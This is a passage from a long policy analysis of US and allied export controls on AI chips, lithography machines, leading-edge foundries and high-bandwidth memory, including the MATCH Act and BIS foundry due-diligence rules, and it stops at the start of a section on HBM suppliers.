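Nvidia knows much more about its customers than this company does, though a customer's name and address don't always show who owns it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners.

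If the company can recognise the rival's own orders but cannot stop other customers from reselling, the rival can still get the component by paying enough to make resale worthwhile. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The cut-off then works more like a heavy tax, because the rival still gets chips but fewer of them for its money.

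## Lithography tools tested against the conditions

Lithography machines are much easier to track than chips. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in some 40 freight containers, while one person can carry an AI module. Lithography machines also come close to meeting the other three conditions, though the case is far stronger for EUV than for DUV. ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, but Chinese factories have bought its DUV machines for years, and a Chinese company has begun to make its own.

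### How the machines work

A lithography machine directs light at a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

$$\text{line width}=k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor $k$ depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25. With $k$ at 0.3, an immersion DUV machine (193 nanometres, $NA$ of 1.35) prints lines about 43 nanometres wide, and a standard EUV machine (13.5 nanometres, $NA$ of 0.33) prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

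Immersion machines are the most advanced kind of DUV tool. A gas laser produces the light, which passes through a column of very precise lenses. A thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture above what is possible in air.

EUV machines need a completely different design because air and glass absorb EUV light, so they work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The source releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hits each one with a powerful laser, turning the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. The tin can also dirty the mirrors. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left ($0.7^{10}\approx 0.028$), so the source has to be very strong.

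| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Argon fluoride laser, from ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan | Tin plasma source from Cymer, with a laser from Trumpf of Germany |
| Optics | Lenses, from Zeiss of Germany for ASML; Nikon makes its own | Mirrors from Zeiss |
| Path of the light | Air, glass and water | Vacuum |

In both kinds of machine, the wafer sits on a stage that moves rapidly under the optics. The stage has to line up each layer with the one below to within a nanometre or two. Errors from the stage, the optics, the mask and changes in temperature all add to the misalignment. If they are independent, the total is

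$$E=\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_n^2}$$

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four errors of 1 nanometre each give a total of 2 nanometres. If one part is off by 3 nanometres, the total is at least 3, however good the other parts are. Anyone copying the tool therefore needs every part to be accurate.

*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in *American Affairs*, attributes ASML's advantage mainly to this integration work. A company that took apart a DUV machine could reuse its ideas for wafer handling, vibration control and system calibration to build an EUV machine, but almost nothing from its light path.

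ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers did not start mass production with EUV until about 2019. A follower should need less time, since it knows which approach worked and can hire people who have done it before.

### Suppliers

ASML has no competitor in EUV, because Nikon and Canon both researched the technology and gave up. If ASML stops selling to a country, no outside supplier could expand to fill the gap.

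Immersion DUV has two established suppliers, ASML and Nikon. ASML has 98.7% of the market, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The remaining suppliers would have to grow about 76-fold to replace ASML for all its customers. Nikon would need much less growth to supply China alone, but it would still have to expand enormously.

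Japanese cooperation matters more for what Nikon might do over a decade than for the machines it could deliver next year. Nikon already has a working machine and makes its own lenses, so a Dutch ban without a Japanese one would give it a large market and a reason to expand.

### Dutch, Japanese and American authority

The Netherlands controls EUV exports directly. SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but after American lobbying the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship it.

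The United States also has some leverage over the machines through their parts. Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML has no other supplier for it. American authority over DUV machines is easier to escape because ASML could in principle use Gigaphoton's lasers, although it would have to redesign and test the machines.

The allied controls on DUV arose because, after the US rules of October 2022, American toolmakers lost Chinese sales that Dutch and Japanese companies could still make. US officials pressed The Hague and Tokyo to follow, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in Washington. Japan then began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September.

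In October 2023 Washington went further and used the American content in two older ASML immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, as grounds to restrict their shipment to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands put both models under its own licensing. American law helped bring about the Dutch control, but licensing decisions were now back with Dutch officials, who had to enforce the control and could decide how strictly to do so.

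*Innovation under Pressure* describes the present form of the three-way agreement as unclear. It also suggests that the American decision to sell H200s to China must have puzzled the Dutch and Japanese governments, since the United States was asking them to withhold much less advanced products.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would replace much of this bargaining with a deadline. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets and describes its stated aim as closing gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers. As introduced, the bill would ban DUV exports to all of China and put tighter restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies, according to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* in Tom's Hardware.

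The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records. A rewritten version prepared for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), defines chokepoint equipment as items that US law can reach and that no "country of concern", such as China, produces in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. These tests closely resemble the conditions of jurisdiction and no substitutes. Because only high-volume production counts, a few Chinese prototypes would not take DUV machines off the list.

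The rewritten text also covers components and treats Chinese toolmakers themselves as restricted facilities, so a Chinese lithography company would find it harder to buy foreign lasers and optics. Chip factories already in China would be exempt if foreign companies own and run them. Allies would get 240 days to adopt matching controls, instead of the 150 in the original bill, with one possible 60-day extension.

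By early December the dispute with the Netherlands over the MATCH Act had become urgent. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reported that the bill might pass that month, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported that the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. It also quoted a European official as saying that the White House had described the MATCH Act as Congress's own initiative.

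A wider DUV ban would take existing customers away from ASML, whereas the EUV ban kept it from entering a new market. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

### Repeated DUV exposures instead of EUV

Chinese chipmakers can partly do without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, a method called multiple patterning. If a factory needs lines 40 nanometres apart but its machine can only print them 80 apart, it can print every second line and etch it into the wafer, then shift the pattern by 40 nanometres and print the lines in between. Tighter spacing takes more passes. Some versions replace part of the extra lithography with extra deposition and etching.

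A layer that needs one EUV exposure may need three or four with DUV. Four exposures take roughly four times as much DUV machine time as one, and the factory also has to make more masks and do more etching and cleaning. Every pass is another chance to misalign the pattern or damage the wafer. If a chip has ten such layers, each with three extra passes, and each pass ruins 1% of the chips, the share that survives the extra work is

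$$0.99^{30}\approx 74\%$$

If each pass ruins 2%, only 55% survive. These failure rates are examples, but small differences in them have large effects because losses compound with each pass.

*Innovation under Pressure* reports that SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips by quadruple patterning on ASML's DUV machines, with low and inconsistent yields on Huawei's most advanced designs. So DUV can substitute for EUV, but it is expensive and becomes a worse substitute as the patterns get finer.

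Without EUV, China also needs more DUV machines to make the same number of chips, and nearly all the good ones come from ASML. A ban on EUV alone therefore still leaves China dependent on ASML, but for DUV machines, which is why American legislators now care so much about DUV.

### China's own DUV machines

China's DUV programme has a history of delays. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long the country's main lithography company, was due to finish a machine for 28-nanometre chips in late 2022. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, the first one reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025. By then another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, had taken the lead in immersion machines.

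The programme now has more money and better coordination. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that Huawei is investing in lithography suppliers and helping get their machines into Chinese factories. Access to factories matters because new machines improve mostly through use, and chipmakers have little reason to risk their wafers on unproven ones. *Innovation under Pressure* argues that US controls solved this problem for Chinese toolmakers by forcing reluctant factories to try domestic equipment.

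In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, started producing immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that testing in a chip factory had begun.

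That is real progress, but a source told Reuters that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JPMorgan's analysts pointed out that a handful of machines does not show that a company can supply high-volume production, which requires accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares five Chinese machines a year with ASML's 130. Even the 20 planned for 2027 would be about 15% of ASML's output.

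ChinaTechNews.com presents the July news as embarrassing for the AI Futures Project, which had forecast a month earlier that China would have immersion DUV machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The forecast could still be right, because five machines delivered for testing are far from commercial scale. But if Aishengna makes 20 machines in 2027 and factories use them for ordinary production, the forecast date will look much too late.

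The machines may also depend on suppliers China wants to replace. The Financial Times found that the Yuliangsheng machine under test at SMIC uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If Aishengna is building that design, its output could depend on how many of these lenses it can get. Other parts, including the laser and the stage, are reportedly Chinese. *Innovation under Pressure* also mentions Chinese work on projection optics, but warns that nobody can check the quoted percentages of local content against the companies' own disclosures.

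### China's own EUV programme

EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, Reuters also reported that the project had help from former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines, and that a production machine was not expected before 2030. The title of James's August 2026 survey still refers to "an EUV prototype with no chips".

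The newest evidence on the light source is a 15-watt prototype that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed in October 2026. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the prototype is three to five years from mass production and still has major problems with power and stability. ASML needed about 250 watts to print some 125 wafers an hour. If speed depended only on power, 15 watts would allow about eight an hour. China may have a better source, since several teams are working in parallel and the main effort is secret. Still, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, concluded that month that China was far behind ASML overall.

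*Innovation under Pressure*, published in early 2026, describes a more optimistic scenario, which it calls speculative and based on unverified reports. Some people in the industry believe that a prototype was complete around early 2024 and that the toolmaker SiCarrier has been fitting it into a full production process. If they are right, China could make limited numbers of chips with EUV by 2027.

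Even with a working EUV machine, a factory would need light-sensitive coatings suited to EUV, nearly flawless masks, and the electron-beam machines that write those masks. The leading makers of mask writers are IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and NuFlare of Japan. China has no known supplier with a comparable machine in production, so mask writers give the United States and its allies a second chokepoint.

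### Sales and stockpiling

Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy machines before a ban, since they could keep them afterward, and ASML's sales to China rose sharply as the controls arrived. The figures to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Sales to China | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15% | €2.7 billion | No EUV |
| 2022 | 14% | €2.9 billion | US rules in October |
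| 2023 | 26% | €7.3 billion | Dutch DUV licences from September |
| 2024 | 36% | €10.2 billion | Dutch licences extended in September |
| 2025 | Nearly a third | – | – |
| 2026 | About 20% expected | – | MATCH Act in Congress |

The last two shares come from *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). China's share was even lower, roughly 16%, in the first half of 2026.

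Sales to China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, but stockpiling explains only part of the rise. ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders from years when it could not make enough machines, and filled many of them in 2023 when other customers postponed deliveries. Chinese companies were also building many factories for older kinds of chips. The lower share in 2026 does not prove that controls are working, because AI demand has greatly increased ASML's sales elsewhere. ASML's chief executive said in October that Chinese demand for equipment remained strong.

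*Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SMIC has enough ASML DUV machines to produce about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, and says the company doesn't need Chinese machines for the critical layers of its 7-nanometre chips. A complete ban on new DUV sales would therefore limit SMIC's expansion but would not immediately cut its output.

Advance warning gives China time to stockpile machines. Under the House text, US officials would have to report what they had done to prevent this before extending the deadline for allies.

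### What ending the servicing would change

Servicing gives the controlling states some power over machines already installed. Lasers wear out, optics degrade and alignment drifts, so factories rely on the maker for parts, software and calibration. The House text would require a licence for nearly all such help at advanced Chinese factories, including remote troubleshooting and staff training.

If a factory starts with $N_0$ machines and loses a share $d$ of them each year, the number left after $t$ years is

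$$N_t=N_0(1-d)^t$$

A fleet of 100 lithography machines that loses 2% a year has 94 left after three years, while one that loses 15% a year has 61. Both rates are hypothetical, and 15% could be too high or too low for machines without ASML's support. Chinese factories could keep machines running by storing spare parts, stripping some machines to repair others and hiring former ASML engineers.

The loss would probably affect advanced chips first. Multiple patterning needs very accurate alignment, so a machine that has drifted slightly may be too inaccurate for a 7-nanometre layer but may still print 28-nanometre chips.

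The Chinese memory maker YMTC offers a partial test. It lost American equipment and servicing in 2022 but kept operating, and Chinese companies such as AMEC and Naura replaced many of its American suppliers. But the American tools were mainly for etching, deposition and inspection, and Chinese toolmakers were already fairly strong in etching and deposition. YMTC's experience is therefore weak evidence of how a factory would cope without ASML.

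ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would make China develop competing machines faster. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible, especially for limits on servicing, because a factory that can no longer rely on its ASML machines has a much stronger reason to accept a worse Chinese one. But China started producing its own immersion machines while it could still buy many of ASML's, so continued sales have not stopped it from developing competitors.

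### What the maker can and cannot see

EUV machines have every feature that makes an item easy to track after it is sold. ASML delivers only about 50 a year, to a few well-known customers. Its engineers spend months installing each one and keep returning to maintain it. Secretly moving an EUV machine to China and running it there without ASML's help would be extremely difficult.

Immersion DUV machines are more numerous, at around 130 a year, and many older ones are in use. They are also large and need servicing, but some have ended up with buyers the controls were meant to exclude. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that Huawei's factories use ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024, some of them probably bought through third parties. The Zeiss lenses in the Yuliangsheng machine suggest that components are harder to track than whole machines.

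A DUV machine's location also doesn't show what the machine is printing. A factory can use the same machine on the same day for 28-nanometre car chips and for one of several passes on a 7-nanometre AI chip. An engineer who visits for a repair may learn something about what the factory is making, but the customer has a strong reason to hide it. A control that depends on what the factory makes is therefore much harder to check than one that covers the whole country. This is a practical argument for the MATCH Act's countrywide ban, although it would also stop sales to Chinese factories that make only ordinary chips.

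If ASML stopped servicing the remaining machines, its engineers would no longer visit the factories, which would turn to technicians with no reason to tell ASML or the Dutch government anything. The controlling states would then know less about how many machines still worked, and they would need that number to judge whether the cut-off was succeeding.

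## Leading-edge fabrication tested against the conditions

A foundry should find it easier than ASML to cut off a customer, because it keeps its machines and sells the use of them, while ASML has to keep track of machines it has handed over. TSMC receives each customer's layout, makes wafers from it and sends them to an address it knows. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes an AI chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so if it learns something worrying about a customer, it can stop wafers that are still in the factory.

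TSMC made between two and three million dies that ended up with Huawei in the years after it stopped taking Huawei's orders. It had a near monopoly and was willing to obey US law, but it did not know the dies were for Huawei.

### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. To replace it for all its customers, the other manufacturers, chiefly Samsung and Intel, would have to increase their output tenfold.

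The gap is much smaller for AI chips alone. Phones and computers use most of the world's advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of them in 2025, or around 400,000 out of 3.2 to 3.5 million. Foundries other than TSMC made about 330,000. If those foundries had dropped all their other work, they could have nearly supplied the four companies, although the designers would first have had to rework every chip for a new process.

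Cutting China off from leading-edge chips requires Samsung's cooperation as well as TSMC's. (Intel uses most of its advanced capacity for its own processors.) Samsung already makes chips for Chinese companies. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that names two of them, Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. If Samsung kept selling, China would probably need only a modest part of its capacity. But South Korea is a US ally, and no foundry outside the coalition has proven it can make 3- to 5-nanometre chips in comparable volume.

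### Who can give orders to a foundry in Taiwan

Because TSMC and Samsung use American machines in their factories, the United States can restrict their chip sales, as it did in the 2020 Huawei case. It used the same power in November 2026, without an order from the South Korean or Taiwanese government. Within three days of BIS announcing that month's rule, both companies had reportedly told Chinese customers that they would hold back some chips until US licences arrived.

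Under Taiwan's own controls, its chipmakers need government permission to build factories in China. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a licence to supply either. These controls give the coalition a second legal basis for restrictions if American policy changes again. However, the list does not stop a restricted buyer from ordering under another company's name.

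Taiwan's position also creates a danger for the coalition. Most of the world's advanced logic chips are made there, and China claims the island and could blockade or attack it. TSMC is building more factories in Arizona, but it told investors in 2025 that, once complete, they would have only about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below.

Export controls widen the gap between American and Chinese exposure to a shutdown of TSMC's Taiwanese factories. In a shutdown, Nvidia, Google and AMD would lose nearly all their new AI dies. Chinese AI developers would lose much less, because the controls have already cut them off from most of what TSMC makes for AI. China would still suffer, since its phone companies use TSMC and its electronics factories need many kinds of Taiwanese chips. But each successful step in denying China advanced chips also removes one of its reasons to keep Taiwan's factories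 running. This makes Fishman's choice between denying technology now and holding the threat in reserve particularly difficult for fabrication.

### What Chinese factories can make

Without EUV, Chinese factories depend on repeated DUV exposures. SMIC is the main producer, with two factories in Shanghai set up for 7-nanometre chips and below. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that each can process about 35,000 wafers a month and that one probably reached that level in 2025. It estimates that new lines at Hua Hong and at Huawei's own factories will help bring China's total to nearly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

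Huawei is building a large manufacturing complex in Shenzhen. If the complex can make 7-nanometre chips, Huawei could move production of most of its advanced chips there from SMIC. *Innovation under Pressure* warns that the complex's timeline is much harder to predict than SMIC's, and therefore doubts an August 2025 Financial Times report that China was aiming to triple its output of AI chips.

SMIC's progress to 5 nanometres is uncertain too. TechPowerUp reported in December 2025 that SMIC had begun volume production on a 5-nanometre-class process called N+3. But *Innovation under Pressure* records rumours in China that any real 5-nanometre chips were coming from TSMC through third parties. The paper, which went to press in early 2026, identified no clear teardown of a Chinese product that settled the matter.

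SMIC's 70,000 wafers a month would come to 840,000 a year, about twice what the four big AI chip designers used in 2025. But Chinese wafers yield far fewer working AI dies, and each die has less computing power because the process is older.

The number of dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

$$n=\frac{\pi r^2}{A}-\frac{2\pi r}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $r$ is the wafer's radius and $A$ the area of a die. The second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. A standard wafer has a radius of 150 millimetres, so it holds about 82 dies of 650 square millimetres, a typical size for a large AI die. The yield is the share of these that work.

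The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. *Innovation under Pressure* uses the analyst TP Huang's assumption of 30 good dies per wafer, which would mean a yield of about 37% for dies of this size. The two figures agree well, but the first comes from unnamed people and the second is based on an assumption.

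The next table gives the number of good dies a year for different yields and different numbers of wafers set aside for AI.

| Wafers a year for AI | 20% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |
| 100,000 | 1.6 million | 3.3 million | 4.9 million |
| 200,000 | 3.3 million | 6.6 million | 9.8 million |

Published estimates of output also differ widely. BIS head Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI chips in 2026. *Innovation under Pressure* gives about 3 million a year as an upper bound for all Chinese designers together.

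Part of this spread comes from counting different things. Each Huawei Ascend 910C contains two large dies, so 200,000 chips would need 400,000 dies. Kessler and Bloomberg were also describing different years, and Bloomberg's figure included dies that Huawei already had in stock.

The figure of 3 million is not really an upper bound. It multiplies 100,000 wafers by 30 good dies per wafer, but 100,000 appears to be what Chinese factories could process in a month. The calculation therefore assumes that AI chips use only about a twelfth of a year's capacity. *Innovation under Pressure* acknowledges that output could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced tools for AI.

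SMIC is unlikely to do that, because it also has to make Huawei's phone and server processors. In late 2025 it apparently agreed to give some capacity to smaller AI chip designers such as Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads, which cannot use TSMC because they are on the Entity List. How SMIC divides its wafers may now matter as much as its yield. A finished AI chip also needs memory and packaging, so the number of good dies is the most chips that can be finished, and the actual number may be lower.

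The uncertainty matters for policy because Rhodium Group's estimates of the American computing lead in 2030 depend heavily on Chinese output. SMIC is already good enough to sustain a Chinese AI chip industry, so leading-edge fabrication only partly meets the condition of having no substitutes. For a buyer that needs millions of chips as good as Nvidia's, it comes much closer to meeting that condition.

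### The TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC notified the US government. Reuters then reported that the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

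CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number of dies matching Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million. Neither figure comes from TSMC's records. Even the lower figure is ten times the number of AI chips Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, or five times if each chip uses two dies.

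The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out several reasons a foundry can fail to recognise a customer's real purpose. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file. Even if it can analyse the file, it may find it difficult to work out how fast the chip will run. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never see the finished product, and a die that looks modest may become half of a powerful module. A customer can also lie about who will use the chip.

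To help foundries spot suspicious orders, BIS had already told them in October 2023 to investigate any chip that would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limits, and foundries had no guidance for those.

This case resembles the earlier example of a monopolist that cannot tell its customers apart. TSMC's market share was no protection, because Huawei could get dies from TSMC itself through one customer that TSMC was willing to serve. The damage was large because TSMC could supply millions of these dies, which a small Chinese foundry with the same difficulty identifying its customers could not have done.

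But controls on fabrication work better than controls on finished chips once someone discovers the deception. A smuggled Nvidia processor keeps working for years after investigators find the smuggler. Huawei could keep the dies it had, but it needed TSMC to keep filling Sophgo's orders to get more. The dies were also easy to trace, because TSMC could compare what TechInsights had found with its customers' designs.

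Discovery depended on outsiders buying and dismantling a Huawei product, long after TSMC had shipped many of the dies. Such teardowns may become harder. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that China's commerce ministry has since put TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities because of its reporting on Huawei designs made at TSMC. Hidden foundry orders also distort estimates of China's own chipmaking abilities, since anyone who mistakes a TSMC die for one of SMIC's will overestimate SMIC's progress.

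### The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025

Until January 2025, a foundry could largely accept a customer's description of a chip as ordinary unless something looked suspicious. That month, BIS issued a rule requiring foundries to assume that any advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless shown otherwise.

1. The foundry looks at its own process. The rule covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and any with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. The foundry knows this without asking anyone.
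2. BIS presumes that such a chip belongs under 3A090.a, the code for the most tightly controlled AI chips, and that its designer means it for data centres. The presumption applies to a foundry or packaging house that wants to export the chip.
3. The exporter can overcome the presumption if a trusted designer, the foundry itself or a trusted packaging house vouches for the chip.
4. If nobody can, the exporter must follow all the rules for a controlled AI chip, including any licence requirement.

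| Who vouches | Who qualifies | What they must state |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | A company that BIS has approved, or an "authorized" one from Taiwan or a listed country, with no parent in China | The chip's performance is below the limits for 3A090.a |
| Foundry | A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
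| Packaging house | A company on BIS's approved list | The same as for a foundry |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS initially approved 24 packaging houses and 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.

To count the transistors, the foundry or packaging house does not rely on the customer's own number. It estimates the total as

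$$N=\sum_i d_i A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the area of die $i$ in the package and $d_i$ is the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million. A die of 300 square millimetres therefore counts as 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but a package with two of them counts as 54 billion. This is why BIS cares so much about packaging. The foundry can measure one die, but only the company that packages it knows how many go into the finished chip.

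Packaging houses thus became a kind of inspector for the foundries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) explains that to join the approved list, a packaging house must give BIS details of its ownership and agree to on-site reviews. It must also keep records of its application, and BIS can suspend or remove it. No company with a Chinese parent can join, because BIS thinks such a company could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

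Authorized designers get easier treatment, but in return the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report with each designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about the customer. Warning signs include a freight company listed as the final destination and a buyer that seems to be paying too much. Under the original rule, from 13 April 2026 a designer had to apply for full approval and lost its authorized status 180 days after applying.

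The rule would probably have caught the Sophgo order even if nobody had suspected Huawei. A die of 650 square millimetres on TSMC's 7-nanometre process counts as about 58 billion transistors, nearly twice the limit, and as a Chinese company Sophgo could not have vouched for it as a designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence. The rule makes the foundry act on things it can measure, whoever the final user is, though it does not make that user any easier to identify.

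The weakness is that someone still has to check who the customers are. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce a Biden-era control requiring chipmakers to investigate their customers.

### The narrower routes of November 2026

Chinese designers could still order advanced chips under the January 2025 rule if the chips had few enough transistors. According to 박, some designers had independent packaging and testing companies confirm that their chips fell outside the controls, and then received them without a US licence. These designers may have followed the rule, since a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors may be legal and still be useful for AI, especially if the buyer can connect many of them.

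*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that also restricts rented computing power, gives designers in places that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. BIS saw a risk in letting these companies use foreign factories without its oversight.

이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a statement from a foundry or packaging house no longer counts if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another listed country of concern, or if the designer is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers must themselves be approved or authorized. 이 describes the target as Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count under the limit and have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan.

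A Chinese designer's only remaining route is a licence, because BIS does not accept companies with Chinese parents as approved or authorized designers. A Malaysian designer with no Chinese owner can still apply for approval. The test for Chinese companies is therefore now based on the designer's ownership instead of the chip's characteristics.

TSMC responded quickly and is stopping some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for competitive AI chips. 박 notes that Samsung has not stopped all its shipments to those Chinese customers and that nobody has confirmed how many chips are affected.

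The broader test also covers many chips that have nothing to do with data centres. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Someone in the industry told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license consumer phone chips, but waiting for licences could seriously disrupt production.

*Innovation under Pressure* points out that the Chinese company Xiaomi has TSMC make its 3-nanometre phone processors, which takes pressure off SMIC. If Washington refused a licence for chips like these, Xiaomi might have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited wafers, and China could make fewer AI dies. In the longer term, though, the extra orders would help pay for SMIC's expansion.

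The new test works only if the foundry can find out who owns its customer. A designer in Taiwan or Germany without BIS approval can still rely on a packaging house's transistor count, so a Chinese company that wants a front now has good reason to set it up there instead of in Singapore. BIS expects foundries to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a foundry is much less able to investigate a customer's shareholders than to measure a die.

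## High-bandwidth memory tested against the conditions

TSMC makes each die to one customer's design, but a stack of HBM is closer to a standard part. Samsung can sell much the same stack to an American chip designer or a Chinese one, and either can store it for a year. This makes HBM easy to stockpile, and Chinese companies reportedly bought millions of stacks in the weeks before a US control took effect.

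### How HBM works

An HBM maker starts with wafers of DRAM. Machines etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. Other machines grind the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres and cut it into dies. The maker then stacks eight or more dies on a base die, whose circuits pass data between the memory and the processor.

Stacking multiplies mistakes. If each layer comes out right with probability $p$, a stack of $n$ layers works with probability

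$$Y=p^{\,n}$$

With eight layers, a success rate of 96% per layer gives a yield of 72%, while 84% per layer gives only 25%. Makers can test dies before stacking them, but they cannot test in advance for damage that stacking causes.

A processor needs HBM because it can calculate only as fast as data arrives. The time for each step of its work is roughly

$$t=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes read}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

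A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second needs 25 milliseconds per token. At 1.6 terabytes a second it needs 62.5 milliseconds, and a faster processor would not help. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, though each conversation adds data that it must also read. Memory speed matters less while the chip processes the user's prompt, because it can handle many tokens each time it reads the weights.

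SK Hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, after working on it with the American chip designer AMD. Five generations have followed (HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4), each moving data faster than the last. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), every major AI chip maker now uses HBM, including Huawei.

### Suppliers

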